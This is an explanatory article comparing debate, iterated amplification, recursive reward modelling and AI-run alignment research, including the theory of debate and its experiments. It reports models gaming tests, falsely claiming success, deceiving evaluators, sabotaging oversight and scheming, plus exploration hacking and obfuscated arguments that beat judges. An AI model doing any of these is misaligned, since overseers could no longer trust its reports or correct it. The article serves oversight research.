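# What debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling and AI-run alignment research each have to assume

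## What are the four proposals, and what is a trust assumption?

Debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and AI-run alignment research are four proposals for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. All four use AI systems to help with the supervision. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the first three proposals in 2018, and OpenAI announced a programme for AI-run alignment research in 2023.

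The four proposals respond to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models. Developers ask people to score or compare a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Human judgment is the only standard for a good output, so an error that people miss gets the same reward as a correct answer.

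*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human evaluators' error rate when judging a model's programs rose from 31.3% before RLHF to 45.7% after it, and that the evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs as correct. When the researchers trained against a more accurate reward, the model misled people far less often and its answers did improve, which suggests that the training signal was at fault. Using a model as the evaluator does not fix this by itself. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes set-ups in which one model repeatedly judges another's work and the scores keep rising while the quality falls.

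People cannot directly judge how well some tasks have been done. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls these tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. People could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy did, but that is far too slow for training. Developers tend to use a quick proxy instead, such as user satisfaction ratings, and a model trained hard on the proxy may learn to manipulate the ratings.

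### The proposals

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes checking answers by having two AI systems debate each other. Given the same question, each system states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge (a person, or a weaker model standing in for one) decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and training on the judge's verdict adjusts both debaters to win more often. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, so the debate follows a single line of argument and stays short even when the complete case for an answer would be enormous. After training, users can take the answer and skip the debate. Irving and colleagues say the proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether that is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

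In iterated amplification, or amplification for short, a person answers a hard question by decomposition, which means splitting it into subquestions whose answers together settle it. Copies of the model in training answer the subquestions, and the person combines the results. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for this team of a human H and several copies of a model X. They train X to predict the team's final answer directly, put the improved X back into the team, and repeat. At the start X answers at random and the person does all the work; later the person mostly coordinates. Repeated splitting ends in leaf questions, which are small enough to answer without splitting them further. The way the person splits questions and combines answers sets the standard for a good answer, and no outside measure is used. The team must outperform a single copy of X, though a modest advantage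 is enough for X to learn from.

Recursive reward modelling keeps the reward model of RLHF but gives AI assistants to the people who train it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a series of agents, each of which helps users train the next. Users train the first agent, A<sub>1</sub>, on tasks they can judge alone. A<sub>1</sub> then helps them judge the output of A<sub>2</sub> by summarising or checking it. Their verdicts train the reward model for A<sub>2</sub>, which in turn helps with A<sub>3</sub>. If an agent writes a fantasy novel, the helpers might extract the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, which are all simpler tasks than writing the book. Leike and colleagues see the scheme as a kind of amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

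AI-run alignment research has AI systems do a growing share of the research meant to make their successors safe. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then running it on vast amounts of computing power to align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave itself four years and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team later collapsed, as the Transformer news article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and moved to Anthropic, still hopes for a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that they can trust to do it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats a version of the idea as a leading proposal. In this version, each generation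 of agents gathers the evidence that the next one is safe.

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are ways to produce a training signal, whereas AI-run alignment research is a plan for who does the research, and the AIs doing it still need a training signal. OpenAI planned to get that signal from AI systems that help evaluate other AI systems. This approach is called scalable oversight, and it includes the three older proposals. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through one example, in which debate is used to train an agent that does AI research inside a company. A research plan that relies on debate in this way needs all of debate's assumptions as well as some of its own.

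### Trust assumptions

A trust assumption is a condition that a proposal needs in order to work but does not itself check or bring about. Some requirements are therefore not trust assumptions. Debate needs two debaters of about equal strength, since a much stronger one could win with lies that the other cannot refute, but developers can meet this requirement within the method by using the same model for both sides. Debate also needs the judge's opinion to settle by the end, because if each new statement swings it back, the verdict depends on who spoke last. Irving and colleagues note that experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. But debate has to assume that the judge is competent enough to settle on the correct answer, because nobody has an answer key for the questions on which people would want to use it.

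The trust assumptions of the four proposals concern the task, the people, what training produces, or the models' motives.

Some assumptions concern the structure of the task. Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where a bare answer gives the evaluator no reasoning to check, and suggest requiring an explanation too. Amplification assumes that questions can be split into smaller ones without losing anything important. Debate assumes that a debater can find the flaws in an argument. This fails for obfuscated arguments, which are known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

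That definition already covers the people involved. Judges may have belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones, which consistently push the model in a wrong direction. Amplification instead requires people to be good at splitting questions. Christiano and colleagues could not test this skill in their experiments because they used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and had a hand-written algorithm split the questions instead of a person.

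A perfect judge would not guarantee that training produces the intended behaviour. In debate, for example, training might never settle on honesty even if it were the best strategy. Irving and colleagues imagine a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practise, and then lose to a debater that has gone back to lying. Behaviour learned in training may also fail to carry over to new situations.

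Assumptions about motives rule out models that work against the process. The central case is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Isolated cheating is common but does not count as scheming. They cite developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A scheming model could go further and use exploration hacking, avoiding certain behaviour in training so that training cannot reinforce it. Motives are also a product of training, but they are listed separately because a scheming model may behave well in exactly the tests that would expose it, whereas an ordinary training fault has no tendency to disappear under evaluation.

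### Rewarding the right behaviour and getting a model that aims at it

Even if the judges make no mistakes and the signal rewards only good behaviour, training might not produce a model that aims at good behaviour. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether the trained model pursues that objective at all.

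The two can differ because models that produce the same outputs in training earn the same reward, whatever goes on inside them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a small-scale example in models that answer science questions. A model rewarded for matching the correct final answer earns the same reward whether it derives the answer or guesses and then verifies the guess. The paper conjectures that this is why models learn to guess, and it leaves the controlled test to future work.

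There is firmer evidence that models can learn more than their training was meant to teach. In one experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family trained on programming tasks with a grader that failed to notice when the model altered the tests. By the end, the model hacked the tests around 80% of the time, compared with nearly 0% for the baseline model. It also deceived about tool use and sabotaged oversight more often than before, while the baseline did both less often. The bad behaviour thus spread well beyond the test hacking that the faulty reward had encouraged, though the experiment doesn't prove that a sound reward would go wrong.

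Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling mainly address the outer problem. They make it less likely that a persuasive error earns a high score (or, in amplification, becomes the answer to imitate). A model could still come to aim for the judge's approval, which coincides with honesty only as long as the judge cannot be fooled. Buhl and colleagues therefore do not rely on debate alone. They also require evidence that the model has not held back from high-reward strategies in training, and they keep training it during deployment in case its behaviour drifts. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its 2023 announcement that favourable generalisation might break down and that models might become able to detect and undermine supervision.

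### A flawed report

The proposals can be compared using a hypothetical case in which an AI research agent submits a long report concluding that a new training method removes deception. A test model gave deceptive answers in many test scenarios before the training and in almost none afterwards. The code runs, the statistics are sound and the text reads well, but some of the test scenarios had leaked into the training data. Because the model had practised on those scenarios, its low rate of deception doesn't show how it would behave in unfamiliar ones. The agent may have overlooked the leak or concealed it.

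The situation is plausible. The agent Buhl and colleagues describe works for about 12 hours in a sealed data centre, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends out something like a research paper. The agent may not report the problem itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out issues in their own work, because they would lose reward for it.

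In debate, an opposing model would allege the leak and show the judge matching entries from the two data sets. This assumes that the opponent can find those entries, that it tries to win rather than collude, and that the judge can tell a real leak from an invented one. In amplification, a person would split the question "Is this report sound?" into subquestions, including whether the training and test data overlap. This assumes that somebody thinks to ask about overlap and that the copies of the model answer correctly. Recursive reward modelling would give the person who scores the report helper models for narrower jobs, such as comparing data sets. This works only if those jobs together cover the flaw and the helpers report their findings accurately. In AI-run alignment research, other agents would audit the data or repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the result. People would have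 to trust that those agents are not scheming and do not share the blind spot of the agent that wrote the report.

A leak is a fairly easy test for all of these, because it is in one place and a person can confirm it by comparing two files once somebody has pointed it out. The report could instead have had clean data but test scenarios so unlike the model's real work that a good score means little. Bowkis and colleagues count judging how much a measurable proxy reveals about alignment among the most important hard-to-supervise tasks in the field. Here there is no matching entry to show a judge, and competent reviewers may disagree even after they have seen everything.

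## When does an honest debater have the advantage?

Debate can reward honesty only if a debater who tells the truth can usually beat one who lies. In 2018, Irving and colleagues claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They supported this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models have limits, and experiments with human debaters in 2020 showed that a liar can exploit such limits by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Researchers have since designed debates that restore the honest side's advantage, but only if the argument meets new conditions.

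### Debaters with unlimited computing power

To analyse the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only the questions it can work out from scratch, a class called P. If one AI system is allowed to give the judge a solution to check, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find, as with a sudoku.

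Adding an opponent further widens the range of questions that can be settled. If one debater makes a statement and the other makes one reply, the first should win when there is a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "every" to that condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided that a description of its state stays reasonably small.

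Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are below 2<sup>n</sup>, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, so Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and after n splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. For n = 1,000, the range holds more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the debate takes only 1,000 splits.

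The judge can also settle a debate by reading very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider an answer that a circuit of s logic gates can compute. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads log<sub>2</sub>(s) bits to find the gate, then three more for its output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits. The same method lets a judge settle any question that debate can efficiently settle, and the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

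But the debaters may have to do an enormous amount of work. In the prime-counting debate, Alice has to know the correct count for every range she mentions, and Bob has to know which of her counts is wrong, which may require counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They wanted to show that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle. Their arguments leave open what happens when an honest debater knows that the opponent is lying but cannot compute where the lie is.

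### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested the 2018 proposal with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to cheat. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that has not seen the later part of the debate. They did not find a similar fix for obfuscated arguments.

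Their example is RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody is known to have factored. A computer can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding any factors, and such a test shows that RSA-2048 is composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime. He picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false, but the honest one cannot tell which to attack. If she could always tell which half of a range contained a factor, she could halve the range about a thousand times and factor the number. The RSA cryptosystem relies on nobody being able to factor numbers like this one.

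In the 2018 game, the honest debater has to lead the judge to a false step in the liar's argument, so knowing that the conclusion is false isn't enough. If she can't find one, she can still object that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But the liar can make the same objection to her argument, because it rests on a proof, also with many steps, that the primality test works. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls flawed, and finds nothing wrong with the steps he checks.

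Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in her proof would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the failure to find one counts in her favour. They saw no similar argument for the honest debater in their physics debates, one of which was about icebergs. The honest arguments there were also long, and an error in any one of many steps could ruin them. For one honest answer, less than half of the tree of subclaims came to around 30 entries. The debaters' largest disagreement on any single small claim was between about 100% confidence and 96%. To side with the honest debater on such claims, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure.

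A debater needs no special knowledge to make an obfuscated argument. He picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He asserts it, argues that it supports his answer, and repeats the process. If his answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. So he soon has several false premises that sound reasonable, and he can use them to defend his wrong answer. Cross-examination can't make him reveal where the flaw is, because he doesn't know.

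Barnes and Christiano concluded that earlier hopes for debate had been "overly optimistic". If the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, they argue, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those with a proof short enough for a checker to verify in polynomial time using random numbers. This class is thought to be far smaller than PSPACE. The restriction matters outside mathematics, because an expert may have good reason, from long experience, to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

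### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes one repair, which is to have Alice write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that one. An honest Bob can find a false step by checking the steps in order. The honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if the dishonest side's computation is unlimited, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

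A competing debater who points out errors lets a weak checker verify the result of a huge computation without an exact mathematical description of it. Earlier methods, in which a single untrusted system proves the result to the checker, need that description. The main theorems behind them fail once the computation consults a black box, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, and human judgment is such a black box.

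The method also allows for disagreement in people's judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, under instructions to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. One debater, Alice, leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would see the flaw. If her opponent, Bob, challenges her, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters. Where the argument needs a random outcome, each debater supplies a random number and the sum determines the outcome, so neither can choose it. In Irving and colleagues' earlier version, which left this problem unsolved, a dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes so that every step looked plausible while the final result was extremely unlikely.

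With uncertain judgments, small errors can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore uses a bound, K, on how far the final answer can move when the judgments move slightly, and the number of human judgments grows with K<sup>2</sup>. People often describe the amount of human judgment needed as "constant", which only means that it does not depend on the argument's length. In the protocol as printed, settling one challenge takes millions of samples of human judgment even when K is 1. The constants in proofs like this are usually larger than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

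The burden is greater for Alice. For a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Much of the 2018 proposal's appeal was that debaters could avoid this by spelling out only the disputed part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that a powerful model may do computations for which there is no transcript of manageable length that people could check. They leave open whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy in such cases.

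### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates that follow one branch of the argument, but changes Bob's task. He now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice then has to find a subclaim on which his estimate is wrong. In the paper's July 2026 revision, the protocol works as follows.

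Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The designers fix three numbers in advance. The depth d is how many times Alice splits a claim, the width q is how many subclaims she makes each time, and the stability parameter ρ (rho) describes how sensitive her argument is to errors in its parts.

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
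2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into q subclaims whose answers settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's distribution and works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if the outcome departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
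5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the new claim under discussion, with the probability that Bob has just given it, and the debate goes back to step 2.
6. After d splits, a person judges the small claim that remains. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she predicted the direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 4 checks that Bob is consistent, because otherwise he could reject a claim while accepting all the evidence for it. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each stage. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the opening reward is at most 1/256, the three rounds of splitting have stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human verdict has a stake of 1. Bob may gain a little early on by giving a false estimate, but he can lose much more when Alice exposes it later.

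Bob can now handle the false claim about a prime number. Alice says that a composite number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob runs a primality test and gives her answer a probability of zero. If exactly one range holds a factor and he has no idea which, he gives each of her ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true and specifies that exactly one is false. If he treated them as independent, there would be about a 35% chance that all ten were true, which would contradict his estimate of zero.

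Alice has to choose a range on which Bob is badly wrong. She can't locate the factor either, so she will most likely pick a range without one, where the correct probability is 100% and Bob's estimate of 90% is off by only 0.1. If she splits that range into ten smaller ones, Bob gives each 99%, and his error falls to 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gets almost no reward for a flaw that neither of them can find.

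### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee for an honest prover depends on two conditions. One is provability, which means that Alice's model can correctly answer the original question and every subquestion in her argument, down to the small claims at the bottom. An expert's well-founded hunch fails this condition if the expert cannot break it down into subquestions and answer them.

Stability means that small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, take the correct answers to the subclaims and replace them with random answers, so that each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be linked in any way. The argument is ρ-stable at that point if, for every ε,

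P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε,

and the condition has to hold at every point that the debate might reach. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of a subclaim given the answers to others, and this caused an error in its main theorem. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim taken by itself. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

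Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with an example about scientific studies. Suppose that 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. If ten of the 40 are overturned, 30 studies remain on each side and the claim fails. Choosing the ten at random keeps the doubt about each one as low as possible. Each supporting study is then wrong with probability 1/4, while the claim fails with probability 1, which is four times as high, so ρ is 4.

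An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true is much more fragile. If exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is false, each has a 1/10 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. Here ρ is 10, the highest value possible for an argument with ten subclaims.

The theorem has two halves, both about Alice's average reward. The completeness half guarantees that if provability and stability hold on nearly all questions, Alice has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on those questions, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/4<sup>4</sup>, or 1/256.

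Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest one. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is an estimator who can hold her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. If Alice is right on 90% of questions, for instance, he can keep her to 0.9/256 plus the margin. Neither provability nor stability is necessary for this half of the theorem.

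Bob can do this in on the order of q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup> steps, where n is the length of the question and each step may include one call to Alice's own model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as not much greater than Alice's, which is true in the sense that it grows only polynomially with the length of the question if everything else stays fixed. The factor 2<sup>3q</sup> arises because Bob has to keep a probability for each of the 2<sup>q</sup> combinations of answers. It equals 64 when Alice makes two subclaims at a time, 32,768 when she makes five and about a billion when she makes ten.

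This term makes the majority example less encouraging. The protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than q, as it is for 60 studies with ρ = 4. But if Alice presented the studies as 60 subclaims in one round, the exponential term would be 2<sup>180</sup>. The formula is only an upper limit from one way of constructing Bob, and another estimator may need less computation. The paper lists the minimum computation Bob needs as an open question.

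### Why a correct argument can still lose

A low ρ helps an honest prover because it forces a lying Bob to make a substantial error somewhere. If Bob gives a probability of zero to a true claim with ρ = 4 and d = 3, he must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim to stay consistent. Alice chooses that subclaim, and he must then be wrong by at least 1/16 about one of its parts, and by 1/64 at the next level. The human verdict exposes that last error, and he loses 1/64, whereas he would have lost only 1/256 by telling the truth from the beginning.

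When a true argument needs all ten subclaims at every level, Bob can spread his false doubt across them, with less on each. He can give exactly the estimates he would honestly give in the prime-number case. The table compares the two cases with the same stakes.

| Stage | Stake | Bob's probability for the claim | Alice's average reward if one unlocatable part is false | Alice's average reward if every part is true |
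|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening estimate | 1/256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First split | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Human verdict | 1 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |

When one part is false, Alice usually gains 0.001 at the human verdict by predicting that Bob's estimate is too low. One time in a thousand she reaches the false part and loses 0.999, which brings her average to zero. When every part is true, she always gains 0.001. That is well below the 1/256 (about 0.004) she would earn if Bob told the truth, so Bob does better by lying. The two arguments look identical until the human verdict, and telling them apart would take on the order of a thousand debates.

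Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, a correct argument may go unrewarded, but an estimator can still prevent a false one from earning the full reward. The loss of usefulness could be serious. Mathematical proofs typically depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical parts of an argument and leaving the rest to debate. Evidence about AI systems can also be fragile. The conclusion of the flawed report on deception depended on correct code and on test scenarios that had not leaked and that resembled real use. Each extra condition like these adds one to ρ.

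A similar condition appears in work on methods without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. In one of the paper's alternatives, a single untrusted model proves its result to a weak checker. This works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers behind it were wrong. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the answers, the checker needs on the order of 100 spot checks, but if one wrong answer could change the result, the checker would have to look at every answer. The paper cites an earlier proof that no single-model method of this kind can cover every computation.

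Doubly-efficient debate avoids that problem for arguments whose steps have definite answers, because Bob can lead the judge straight to the wrong step. When he cannot find that step, sensitivity to small errors becomes an obstacle again. No one yet knows whether a better protocol could work without stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops another protocol based on this sensitivity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity.

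The honest side's advantage is thus narrower than the 2018 claim suggested. An honest prover can win if the right answer has a stable argument and the prover can find it and answer all its parts, but the theorem does not guarantee that every true answer has such an argument. An honest estimator can stop a dishonest prover from winning without finding the flaw in the prover's argument. The compute this takes is comparable to the prover's as long as each claim is split into only a few parts and the debate is only a few levels deep.

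### An equilibrium is not a trained model

To apply this theorem to training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best response to it. They prove that if Alice leads and both players are close enough to such an equilibrium, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is now a tolerance that the designers choose. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against something close to his best response.

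The conditions are strict. For ε = 0.01, which guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time, provability and stability may each fail on at most ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> of the questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is one question in 25,600. The players must also come within 0.00004 of their best possible rewards. Bob's margin η must be just as small, which makes the factor 1/η<sup>2</sup> in the computation he needs about 655 million. A deeper debate or a less stable argument tightens these limits and increases Bob's computation.

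The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs him by starting with uniform guesses and correcting them wherever Alice's model could still tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time for the questions that matter, so the procedure, in the paper's words, "cannot be run". The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but ordinary training learns only from debate rewards and might never find it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues knew of no theory to explain why self-play should settle on optimal play, and they called the hope that nearly optimal debaters would be honest "far from a solid argument".

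Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average reward, because a prover who is often wrong will earn less than 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. This holds only if Bob is close to his best response, since a dishonest Alice could earn that much or more against a poorly trained Bob. To check, developers could freeze Alice and keep training Bob to see whether her reward drops. If it doesn't, either Alice is honest or training has failed to find a Bob who can beat her. Her reward would also stay up if Bob held back on purpose, which would be a case of exploration hacking.

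The theorem also assumes that the human judges the final small claim correctly. Buhl and colleagues therefore list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

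## What have debate experiments found?

Experiments on debate usually measure how often judges reach the right verdict after reading a debate. That figure can rise even if honesty has no advantage, because the debate may give judges facts they lacked, or one debater may be better than the judges at spotting wrong answers and pass on its opinion. For debate to work as a training method, the honest side also has to win more often than the dishonest side when both try hard.

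Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Consultancy stands in for ordinary feedback training, where the judge hears only from the model that produced the answer.

### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns between humans did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judges, who were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the passage and found gains with AI debaters, and more persuasive debaters raised judges' accuracy further. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) hid nothing from the judges, debate did not consistently make them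 more accurate than answering alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes this record as mixed.

A judge who hasn't read the passage can learn a lot from one well-chosen quotation, even if the debate does nothing to expose lies. Success in these experiments shows that debaters can find evidence and that judges can use it. Developers checking an AI agent's research report could usually open all of its files themselves, but would have difficulty telling whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Hiding a text from the judge does not reproduce that difficulty.

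### When the critic is better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answer to a problem was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The stronger model acted as both the proposer, which gave the answer, and a critic, which said whether it agreed and why. The proposer and critic then exchanged speeches. The problems came from competitive programming and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers could mark every answer automatically, so they knew which verdicts were right.

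Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most of the answers are right. The table shows how much debate improved this score over consultancy. It also shows, for a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, how often the judge worked through the answer itself.

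| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked the answer, consultancy | Judge checked the answer, debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

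The last two differences are not statistically significant. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. First, the critic has to classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, which was true of the three pairings that gained. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge often only summarised what the critic said, and it checked answers far less often than it did without a critic.

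The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate still failed in two pairings, so that advantage isn't enough. The critic's lead over the judge mattered instead. But both conditions were unmet in the same two pairings, and the three successful pairings used the most capable models. Five pairings are too few to show which condition debate depends on, or whether both reflect general capability. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

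These gains are evidence of a better critic, but only weak evidence about whether honest arguments win debates. The critic was free to agree with the proposer and had not been rewarded in training for winning. Most of its mistakes came from approving wrong answers, and it seldom invented a fault. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect adopted the opinion of a sincere and more accurate adviser. The result is still useful for training, because debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. Approving a wrong answer is the worse error, because it teaches the model to repeat its mistake.

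The later speeches made no measurable difference. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate. Elasky and colleagues' result therefore supports asking for one independent critique, but it does not test the step-by-step narrowing that the theoretical protocols rely on. They add that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they did not study.

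### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They assigned one copy to defend a true statement about the subject and the other to defend a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were people without expertise in the subject, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about it. Each judge chose between the two statements, read one debate and chose again.

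Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it. In consultancy, where one model argued for an assigned statement and the judge could ask questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study collected 507 human judgments across five experimental conditions, and the rise to 57.6% comes from only one of them. The debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group and finished about nine points above it. That final gap could easily be chance in groups of this size.

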